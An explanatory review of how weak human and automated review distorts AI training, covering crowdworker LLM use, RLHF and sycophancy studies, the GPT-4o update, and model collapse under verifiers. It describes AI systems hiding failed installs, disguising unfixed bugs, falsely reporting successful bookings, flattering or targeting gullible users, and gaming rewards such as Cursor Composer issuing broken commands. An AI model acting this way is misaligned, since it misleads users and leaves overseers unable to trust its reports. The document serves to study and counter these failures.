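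A follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated that around 30% of workers used large language models. Asking workers not to use them, and showing the text as an image so that it could not be copied, cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers who left strong evidence of AI use, such as text pasted with traces of ChatGPT's interface, only 11 admitted it. These figures are from 2023, and chatbots can now read an image as easily as text.

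More recent evidence suggests the problem persists but is a poor measure of its size. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing some that a language model had produced. These researchers mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast completion, so they may have missed workers who used a model carefully and wrongly accused some who hadn't used one. About one in seven of the 44 had kept such answers in the dataset without treating them differently.

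Some people who train leading chatbots also use AI in their work. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI have dismissed several for doing so. Internal rules forbid AI use even by the reviewers who check other contractors' work. Mercor, one of the suppliers, said it removes anyone it catches. The contractors spoke anonymously, and the article gives no reliable estimate of how common the practice is.

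Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they sometimes chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst. Choices copied from a chatbot can do more damage than random ones, because they repeat the chatbot's errors consistently and look like careful human work. If the chatbot is also the model in training, it is trained on its own evaluations of its output as if they were human feedback.

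The two Veselovsky studies and the survey concern written answers, so they don't establish how many preference labels come from AI. AI use is probably harder to detect in preference labels, since a click to choose between two replies has no writing style to inspect.

### When suggestions are worth the loss of independence

A model can point out things that people miss. The language-learning company Duolingo tags short sentences by the kind of speaker they suit, such as a parent or a vegetarian. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) compared Duolingo's routine human tags with later expert-reviewed ones. For eight of the nine tags, more than 90% of the original annotators' positive labels were right, but the annotators often found only about half of the sentences that should have had the tag. A language model spotted some that they had missed, including an Italian sentence meaning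 "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the model and annotators disagreed, and they had also revised the tagging rules.

In EduPanel, a biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it alone, but the AI system flagged the mistake.

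Suggestions can therefore make labels more accurate on average while making them less accurate on the items the model gets wrong, where it needs correction. Suppose a model is right on 90% of items, and a reviewer working alone would be right on 80%, regardless of whether the model is right. If the reviewer copies the model half the time, accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on the items the model gets right and falls from 80% to 40% on those it gets wrong. Overall accuracy improves from 80% to 85%, but the gain comes entirely from items the model already gets right. Shi and colleagues found a similar split in their AI safety questions.

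Someone who only needs the labels should usually take the extra five points, as should a developer whose suggestions come from a better source than the model being trained. Beck and colleagues found that new models trained on assisted students' labels matched the experts' labels better than those trained on unaided students' labels, probably because the suggestions had passed on some of what the experts knew.

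A developer who trains or tests a model on labels that the same model has influenced should be much more selective about using its suggestions. Suggestions are most likely to do more good than harm when they point out omissions that are hard to notice but easy to check. For example, a reviewer can look up when DNA replicates. Whether a New Yorker's remark counts as "basing decisions on data" is a matter of judgment, so accepting the suggestion there mostly replaces a person's reading with the model's.

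Reviewers can label before seeing the AI's suggestion, even for omissions. Duolingo's annotators and those in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, committed to a label before they saw the model's answer.

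## How training for approval exploits weak review

Even reviewers who judge independently miss some errors, and the effect of those errors on the next model depends on how the developer uses the reviewers' verdicts. A model trained to imitate approved outputs repeats these errors about as often as they appear in the data. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries many outputs, a reward model or a user's response scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If reviewers tend to approve a certain kind of error, training rewards that error, and the model can end up making it far more often than it appeared in the outputs they reviewed.

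Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this process. If the original model gives reply y with probability p(y), and the reply's reward is r(y), the trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

p(y) × e^(βr(y)),

where β measures how strongly training pursues reward. Suppose that 5% of a model's replies to some question are wrong but convincing, the rest are right but plain, and the reward model scores the convincing ones one point higher. If reviewers approve everything and the next model imitates it, the share of wrong replies stays at about 5%. Optimising for the reward raises it to 13% when β is 1, 51% when β is 3 and 89% when β is 5.

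Optimisation also amplifies good judgement. If the right replies score a point higher instead, the share of wrong ones falls to about 2% when β is 1 and 0.3% when β is 3. Shapira and colleagues tested both directions by drawing several replies to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they drew more replies, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreeing with a user's false belief and fell on the others. Under strong optimisation, though, sycophancy can rise even when replies that correct the user score higher on average, because a few agreeing replies have extremely high scores.

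### Being right and seeming right

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug (the numbers here are invented). It can attempt a real fix, which works half the time, and report failure when it doesn't. Or it can write a patch that hides the symptom and report success. The reviewer always approves a real fix, never approves an admitted failure, and approves a patch that hides the symptom if they don't notice the problem, which happens with probability 1 − s. The table shows the average number of attempts each approach needs to get one approval.

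| Catch rate (s) | Real fix | Disguised patch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 10 |
| 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 2 | 1.4 |

As the reviewer weakens, disguising a bug becomes an easier way to win approval, while fixing it stays just as hard. If real fixes work with probability w and the reviewer catches a share s of disguised patches, disguise becomes the easier route once s falls below 1 − w. On hard bugs, where w might be 20%, this happens when the catch rate falls below 80%. With a reviewer who catches 70% of disguised patches, training therefore favors real fixes on the easier bugs but disguises on the hard ones, where the reviewer's fading skill would probably also show first.

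An agent can do better still by attempting the real fix and disguising the result only if it fails. If the real fix works half the time (w = 50%), this strategy earns approval 60% of the time when reviewers catch 80% of disguised failures, and 85% of the time when they catch 30%. Honest reporting earns approval 50% of the time. Unless getting caught is penalized more than admitting failure, the strategy beats honesty at every catch rate below 100%. Training reinforces whatever earned approval, so the agent can learn to do this without intending to deceive anyone.

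*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem for reviewers who see only part of the work. In one example, an agent installs software and the reviewer sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so when the log doesn't mention a component, the reviewer has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. If the reviewer thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the learned reward favours hiding. The researchers calculated the exact level of suspicion at which the reward stops favouring hiding, and their simulations with an artificial reviewer matched it.

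Too much suspicion can also distort training. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and an overly sceptical reviewer assumes that silence means the agent skipped the step. Training then favours long, detailed logs that the reviewer would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when feedback of this kind leads training away from the truly best behaviour, the resulting agent must make reviewers overestimate its work more, sacrifice real performance so that they underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the reviewer.

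### What happened to evaluators in 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in real people. The researchers applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to two models with about 7 billion parameters each, small by today's standards, and had people judge outputs from before and after the training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired on the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten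 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. For this task, the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, which imitated the simple checks people had made in a pilot study. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Catch rate |
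|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59% → 35% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53% → 30% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70% → 52% |

After training, the outputs were correct barely more often. The evaluators were still trying. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). The catch rate therefore depends on what the model produces as well as on the reviewer, so training for approval can lower it even if reviewers keep all their skill.

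In the first row of the table, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss. About half of the model's answers were right, so an error rate of 58.5% means they rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The odds formula given earlier implies that a training set built from their approvals would have contained a larger share of wrong answers than the unreviewed answers did.

The trained reading model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model's wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which led evaluators to rely on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%.

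### A failed replication

Later work has weakened the case that ordinary RLHF does this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading task was close to impossible during training. The program cut passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

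Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. The programming task had the same problem to a lesser degree, with roughly a third of its task descriptions cut short. Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because hurried human reviewers can't check long documents either.

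Both sets of results fit the bug-fixing example. Persuasion was the only way to earn more reward when the model could hardly ever find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, but training led the model towards right answers when it could find them and the reward model could check them. The human study still shows that people can become much worse at judging outputs optimised this way, but it is little evidence of how often a well-built training process would produce such outputs.

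### Approval from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had earlier simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), repeatedly training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to report a successful booking or suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

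The researchers used other language models to play the users in therapy-like conversations, and made a small share of these users gullible and willing to reward encouragement of harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from the information it was given and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If a model can recognise the reviewers who catch least, a good average catch rate offers little protection. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how many real people would reward it.

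Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how training for users' immediate satisfaction changes what a shopping assistant claims. They gave the assistant information that showed a product had a feature the user wanted, showed it lacked the feature, or left this unknown. Before the training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters claimed the feature was present in 20.9% of the unknown cases and 11.8% of the cases where it was absent. After the training, it did so in 84.5% and 67.9%. With the three kinds of case equally common, as in the test, the share of positive claims that the information supported fell from 73% to 39%.

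The model's internal estimates of whether the feature was present, read from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, did not get correspondingly worse. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it. A model that had merely inherited its reviewers' mistakes would be more likely to get the facts wrong.

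### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

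A little arithmetic shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Imagine that a flattering but wrong reply scores −1 on the main reward and +2 on user feedback, and that user feedback has weight u in the total. The reply then earns

−(1 − u) + 2u = 3u − 1.

Training discourages it when u is below one third and encourages it when u is above that. The model's behaviour can reverse without any change in the users or the main reward.

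User approval also helped the update pass testing. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it has since called "the wrong call". The same preference for agreeable replies could therefore push the model towards flattery in training and count in its favour in testing.

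This episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a well-resourced developer. The exact cause is less certain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the thumbs ratings. The episode also provides no evidence about declining skill, since people who prefer agreement can reward it without having lost any ability.

### Would tired reviewers train agents to discourage scrutiny?

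Mitchell and colleagues extend the idea with the feedback loop described earlier, in which tired users' hurried approvals teach an agent to produce work that discourages careful checking. They write that "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." They add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could also choose its explanations and timing to hide problems.

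Mitchell and colleagues argue that users' ability to give bad ratings to an agent that hides things from them may not be enough, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical. They say developers should check approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing. Their case is plausible, but it combines findings about separate steps.

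They do suggest ways to look for the effect. One is to track whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show more signs of fatigue. Another is to plant known errors in its work and see whether users catch them. A correlation between style and fatigue would not be enough to show the effect, because tired users may ask for shorter summaries, and an agent can adapt within a conversation without retraining.

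A more decisive test would be to train two copies of the same agent on the same tasks, one with approvals from rested reviewers and the other with approvals from reviewers at the end of a long shift. Fresh reviewers would then check both agents' work, with the same errors planted in each. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the reviewers should spend less time on the second agent's work and miss more of the errors.

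### Ways to make honesty pay

Developers can change the incentives without improving the reviewers. Return to the agent that has failed to fix a bug. If approval earns 1, admitting failure earns 0 and a false claim of success costs k when the reviewer catches it, then a false claim earns on average

(1 − s) − ks,

which is positive only if s is below 1/(1 + k). With no penalty, lying pays against any reviewer who ever misses anything. When k is 4, it pays only if the catch rate is below 20%, so even a reviewer who catches just 30% of false claims makes honesty the better policy.

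Reviewers' false rejections limit how large the penalty can be. If reviewers reject 20% of genuine successes as false claims and k is 4, a truthful report of success earns an average of 0.8 − 4 × 0.2, or zero, so the agent gains nothing by doing the work. Jackson and colleagues report a related problem with Cursor's Composer, which learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Its rate of edits was falling steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Composer had also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands from training. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

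Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty that applies only when a reply agrees with a user's false belief. It is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the earlier example, where wrong replies had a one-point advantage, the penalty would be one point, which would hold their share at 5% but not reduce it. The proposal is theoretical, and it needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, which training could teach the model to evade.

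Training can reward outcomes instead of human approval. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness rather than a stand-in for human approval, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less. Few everyday tasks have an answer key, but automated checks can provide one for some, and delayed evidence can help with others. For example, Cursor measures whether an agent's edits remain in the user's code, which a reviewer can't tell from a first impression. Jackson and colleagues also argue that people with real work to finish are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each attempt to game the reward acts as a bug report, though this holds only for tricks that users eventually notice.

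Newer models may flatter less because developers now look for it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch. The experiments described here mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show how today's models behave. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested six models that also predate the current frontier, asking them to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and then contradicting their answers. The models abandoned a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials. Models built to reason at length were less inclined to believe reviews at first, but pushback shifted them about as much as it shifted the others. The reported loss of accuracy averaged 6.3 points, about half of what the reported changes of answer imply, so the size of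 the harm is uncertain.

A model could score better on flattery tests and still exploit its reviewers. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into training, the models did better on standard safety tests but kept much of their harmful behaviour. Using another AI model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

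## Training on model outputs, with and without a verifier

Retraining can make a model worse even when there are no reviewers to mislead and no rewards to exploit. If each new model learns from unchecked examples generated by the last one, it picks up the chance errors in those examples and adds some of its own. Checking the examples can stop this decline, but the model then tends to take on the checker's errors.

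### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 2 of 200 real medical cases involve a rare condition. A simple model learns this 1% share and generates 200 new cases, each with a 1% chance of involving the condition. The next model trains only on the new cases and repeats the process.

There is a 13% chance that none of the 200 new cases involves the condition. If that happens, the next model learns a share of zero, and no later model can produce a case of it. If the new sample instead contains three or four such cases, the share rises at first but continues to change at random in later rounds. The chance that the condition has disappeared is slightly more than half after five rounds and about 70% after ten.

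This is called model collapse, a name that comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They found that indiscriminate training on model outputs caused irreversible defects, in which the "tails of the original content distribution disappear", meaning that the rare cases are lost. The effect appeared in large language models and in variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data such as images and generate new examples.

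### Keeping the real data

The loss depends on discarding the real cases. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if the developer keeps the original data and adds each new batch of generated examples to it. In the medical example, the two real cases stay in the training set, so the condition can't vanish from it.

The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate for an average. If a model estimates a population's average height from 100 people, and individual heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, its typical error is 10/√100, or 1 cm. The model then generates 100 heights around its estimate, with the same spread, and the next model averages only those. Each round adds an independent error with the same variance as the first, and these variances add. After 20 retrainings, the error variance is 21 times the original, so the typical error is √21, or about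 4.6 cm.

If the developer averages everything collected so far, the new error in the second batch counts for only half of the updated average, the one in the third batch for a third, and so on. The variance, in units of the original, is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical error therefore stays below 1.3 cm, however often the developer retrains.

Accumulation prevents the decline but doesn't improve the model, because the generated heights contain no new information about people. New information has to come from outside. It can come from a verifier, which is any human or automated check that decides which outputs enter the training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* left human filtering for future work.

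### How good a verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found a sharp answer for a simple case. Their examples belong to two classes, each of which forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, and a model labels the points with error rate e. A verifier rejects a share s of the wrong labels and a share q of the right ones, judging each example independently. A new classifier, which separates the classes with a straight boundary, then trains on an unlimited supply of the examples that remain. It matches the best possible classifier on every point if

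e < (1 − q) / [(1 − q) + (1 − s)],

and gives the opposite answer on every point if e is above that value.

Rearranged, the inequality only requires that right labels outnumber wrong ones in the training set, a contamination rate below 50%. If a reviewer catches 30% of wrong labels and never rejects a right one, the inequality can hold for a model that is wrong up to 59% of the time. With no reviewer, the limit is 50%, so a model that is wrong 40% of the time could still train a perfect successor.

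That is possible because the wrong labels in this theory act like random flips, which cancel out over enough data. Errors that cluster are more harmful. In the earlier example of a reviewer who had lost skill on hard cases, 49% of the approved hard cases were wrong. A model that learned those cases separately would be barely on the safe side of the threshold, and it would cross it if the reviewer's catch rate on them fell from 20% to below 18%.

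The change from perfect to useless is more gradual when data is limited. Feng and colleagues simulated a verifier whose boundary was tilted 15 degrees from the true one. Training on about 10,000 of the examples it selected worked better than training on more, which they call surprising. Part of the reason may be that more data averages out random errors but not a tilt that affects the whole selection.

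They also tested the idea on a model that calculates eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix. The model had trained on 200,000 correct examples and was within 1% of the right answer 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was within 1% of the right answer 60% of the time. A verifier could find those accurate answers, but the model's own probabilities did not help pick them out.

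A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers then let wrong answers through at various rates, and the new model began to outperform the original when their threshold measure, the right-hand side of the inequality above, reached about 0.65. This corresponds to a catch rate of about 46% with no false rejections. At that rate, roughly two thirds of the training answers would still have been wrong.

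Taken literally, the theory would have required a catch rate of 75%, since 80% of the original model's answers were wrong. The requirement was probably looser in the experiment because an answer that is off by 1.1% counts as wrong but is almost as useful for training as a correct one. A wrong drug dose or a software bug may do more harm.

In a third test, Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a news summary dataset, had it summarise all the articles, and retrained it on selected summaries. When they selected the eighth of these summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones, the new model beat one trained on the full human-written set. They also tried Llama 3 as the verifier, keeping the summaries it gave the highest probability. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selection worked no better than a random one. Llama 2's own selection worked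 better than both, partly because it could choose from many articles that were not in its original training set.

Skill at a task is therefore a poor predictor of skill at selecting good outputs from another model. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often a verifier accepts correct outputs, and how often it accepts wrong ones, before training on its selections. The same advice would apply to human reviewers, including experts.

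### How the model moves towards the verifier

A reviewer with a mistaken belief will make the same mistake every time. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what such a verifier does to a model over many rounds. The model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, and one set of weights is correct. The verifier has its own weights, called its knowledge centre. It accepts an example if the number is close enough to what those weights predict, and it gives only a yes or a no. Its bias is the distance between its knowledge centre and the correct weights, and its selectivity is how close the number has to be.

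In the height example, suppose the true average is 170 cm, the model's estimate is 168 cm and the verifier's centre is 171 cm. The model generates heights around 168 cm, and the verifier rejects more of the short ones than the tall ones. The accepted heights therefore average more than 168 cm, and their average becomes the next model's estimate. The table gives the estimates for two verifiers, assuming unlimited generated data and a constant spread of 10 cm.

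| Rounds of retraining | Strict verifier (accepts within 10 cm) | Lenient verifier (accepts within 20 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168.0 | 168.0 |
| 1 | 170.1 | 168.7 |
| 2 | 170.7 | 169.2 |
| 3 | 170.9 | 169.6 |
| 10 | 171.0 | 170.8 |

With the strict verifier, the model is almost exactly right after one round and then gets worse. With the lenient verifier, it ends at the same point but takes longer to get there. Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this for their setting: the model converges to the verifier's centre, and the verifier's strictness changes only the speed. Without a verifier, the model drifts in no consistent direction, and more data can limit the accumulation of random errors but not reverse it.

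A single round trades variance for bias. Suppose that the first estimate comes from n real people, so its random error has a variance of 100/n. The strict verifier closes about 71% of the gap between the model and its own centre. Random errors shrink to 29% of their former size, but the average estimate also moves 71% of the way towards a centre that is wrong by b. The expected squared error after one round is therefore about

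0.29² × 100/n + 0.71² × b².

If b is 1 cm and the first estimate came from 50 people, the squared error falls from 2.0 to 0.67. With 400 people, it rises from 0.25 to 0.52, because the model was already more accurate than the verifier. With 150 people, one round lowers it from 0.67 to 0.56, but a second raises it to 0.84, and further rounds take it to 1. A developer who tested only the first round would conclude that the verifier was helping. (The formula ignores the random error from a limited number of generated examples, which Yi and colleagues treat as a separate term.)

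A verifier that improves a poor model can thus damage a good one. Human review faces this problem as AI systems improve, because reviewers who once knew more than the model may start correcting it towards their own mistakes.

Convergence also requires a growing supply of accepted examples. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the number per round stays fixed at n, then however many rounds the model trains for, it has at least a one-in-four chance of falling short of the best possible reward by at least an amount proportional to 1/√n. Later rounds shrink the errors of earlier ones, so precision matters most near the end. In the paper's tests on image denoising and mathematical reasoning, increasing the number of examples over the rounds worked better than keeping it constant.

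### Tests on digits and summaries

Yi and colleagues confirmed the long-run result in a 60-round simulation, where the model moved toward the biased verifier's centre rather than the truth. They then tried a more realistic task, generating images of handwritten digits. The first model trained on only 500 real images. The verifier was a separate model trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones. In each round, it kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that looked most real.

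After 40 rounds with the strongest verifier, the images had a Fréchet inception distance of 21.17. This score compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. A model trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without a verifier, the images degraded severely, and with weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed.

This is an impressive recovery from 500 images, but the strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000, so information from all of them still reached the generator through the verifier's yes-or-no verdicts. Yi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the lack of variety in the first 500 images and partly to the verifier, which rejected images of the harder kinds too often.

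For the summary test, the researchers trained SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of a news dataset. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the articles, and the researchers retrained it on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Its score rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without selection, the score fluctuated around its starting value, which is stagnation more than collapse. The verifier had access to the human-written summaries, so the test supports the claim that checking helps but provides little evidence about the effects of a biased verifier.

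Yi's gradual curves and Feng's sudden threshold describe different situations. A two-class classifier only has to choose the correct class, so with unlimited data a small majority of correct labels works as well as a large one, whereas a numerical estimate gets worse as bias increases. Feng and colleagues also study a single round in which wrong labels cancel out, while the verifier's bias in Yi's model shifts the estimate in the same direction every round. Wrong labels that cancel out do little harm until they form a majority, but a consistent bias of any size does harm once the model is accurate enough.

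### When stricter checking teaches less

Even an unbiased verifier can select a poor training set. If a model gives nearly the same answer each time it attempts a question, a strict verifier accepts only answers to questions the model already answers well, so retraining mostly reinforces what the model can already do. If the answers vary, the verifier also accepts some good answers to hard questions, and the model can learn from them.

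Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, work this out for a verifier that knows the right answer and accepts any output within a distance δ of it. The model adds random noise of size σ to its outputs. If σ is smaller than δ, and δ is smaller than the model's typical error, checking hardly reduces that error. If δ is small compared with σ and enough outputs pass, repeated retraining works very well. The contribution of the starting error to the expected squared error then shrinks each round to at most

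2(δ/σ)⁴ / 9

of its previous size. Halving δ divides this bound by 16. Too much noise is also harmful, because fewer outputs pass and the model has less to learn from, so a moderate amount works best.

A strict verifier has another drawback when the developer updates only some of the model's weights, a common way to save computing power. The frozen weights keep their errors, which also affect the examples that pass the check. As the verifier becomes stricter, too few examples pass to average out these effects, and the model's error can fall at first and then rise.

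Sheen and Zhou tested their theory on ratings of how similar two sentences are, from zero to five. They fitted a model to 2,048 pairs that people had rated, used it to generate 32,000 noisy ratings for other pairs, and accepted those close enough to the human rating. Intermediate strictness gave the best results, whether they updated all the weights or half of them. The theory, which uses an ideal verifier, may not fully explain this, because the human ratings were noisy too. Very strict checking against a noisy rating would select outputs that matched its noise.

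Sheen and Zhou's result differs from Yi's partly because the settings differ. Yi and colleagues fix the number of accepted examples in each direction, so a strict verifier can't distort the mix of questions. In Sheen and Zhou's model, a strict verifier can distort the mix, and strict human reviewers could do the same. A company that told its reviewers to approve only flawless outputs might end up with a clean training set full of cases its model already handled.

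### Choosing the best of several

Many reviewers choose between outputs instead of accepting or rejecting them one at a time. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four images and lets the user enlarge one, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model trains on the outputs people chose from the previous model.

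In their model, a selector sees K outputs and chooses one with probability proportional to e^r, where r measures how much people like that output. When K is very large, one round of choosing and retraining multiplies each output's probability by e^r, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After several rounds, the probabilities follow the formula given earlier for reinforcement learning, with the number of rounds in place of β, the strength of optimisation. Repeatedly training a model to imitate people's choices therefore has the same effect as reinforcement learning, without a reward model.

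In the earlier example, where 5% of replies are wrong but convincing and have a one-point advantage, their share therefore reaches 89% after five rounds. Choosing between only two replies at a time slows this growth, and the share reaches 7% after one round, 28% after five and 80% after ten.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the model improves fastest, by the selectors' standards, when its outputs differ most in appeal. The process reduces that variety until, in the limit, only the outputs that people like best remain, and even good outputs that are slightly less popular disappear.

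They demonstrated this with a model that generates small photographs of ten kinds of object. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and an automatic selector chose 2,500 for retraining. When the selector favoured images that a classifier rated as likely to be airplanes, the model was generating almost nothing else within ten rounds. A less obvious bias appeared when the selector favoured images the classifier could identify with confidence, whatever they showed. The classifier was more confident about some kinds of object than others, so those kinds took up a growing share of the images. Human reviewers who prefer outputs they can judge easily might similarly reduce the share of hard cases, although the experiment did not involve people.

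Mixing real images back into the training set, so that they made up two thirds of it, kept the ten kinds roughly balanced while the selector's average score still rose. In the example with convincing wrong replies, if 60% of each training set is original replies and the rest is chosen from pairs, the share of wrong replies settles at about 7% instead of approaching 100%. The original replies keep the model near its starting point, where 5% of replies were already wrong.

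Zhao and colleagues extend the analysis to selectors with different tastes. They show that without original data the outcome is unstable: a tiny change in preferences can lead to a completely different model. Two equally popular styles can coexist indefinitely, but a lead of 0.1 points turns an even split into 99 to 1 after 46 rounds with large K. They prove that the process is stable if original data makes up more than 1 − 1/K of each training set. That is half for choices between two outputs and three quarters for choices among four, which is a lot for a company that relies on user feedback. The condition is sufficient, so a smaller share might also work.

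Selection can also fail because of who selects the outputs or which models train on them. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, cite earlier work by Wei and Zhang showing that noisy or hostile selectors can disrupt the move towards people's preferences. They also study two models that train partly on each other's outputs. In one simulation with weak links between the models, using more human-selected data for the first model improved both models' scores. With strong links, the first model still improved, but the second got worse.

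Zhang and colleagues also argue that more selection can make a model worse by its own users' standards. Their main worked example is less convincing because it compares equilibria, and with the numbers they chose, repeated retraining would move the two models away from the equilibrium. The broader concern is still reasonable, since a company can't control how other developers' models use its outputs, or how those models affect the data it later collects.

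### Stable but wrong

A verifier can therefore prevent collapse and still teach the model the verifier's errors. Collapse reduces variety, and in severe cases anyone can see that the outputs have become worse. But a model that has learned a verifier's bias can produce varied, fluent work that passes review.

In the height example, the strict verifier accepts 66% of the first model's outputs and 68% of the final model's, even though the model is much less accurate after ten rounds than after one. More generated data would only bring the model closer to 171 cm. Correcting the model would require heights from real people or a verifier with a different bias.

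The verifier's centre in this example stays at 171 cm, and all the verifiers and selectors in these studies are also fixed. But human reviewers can change while the model trains on their verdicts. If their views shift towards the model's, or their skill fades, the point the model is approaching moves too.

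## Automated checks as a substitute for human reviewers

An automated check doesn't get tired or lose skill from lack of practice, so it could in principle replace a reviewer whose catch rate is falling. But retraining moves a model towards whatever its verifier accepts, so the check has to supply information about the right answer that the model lacks.

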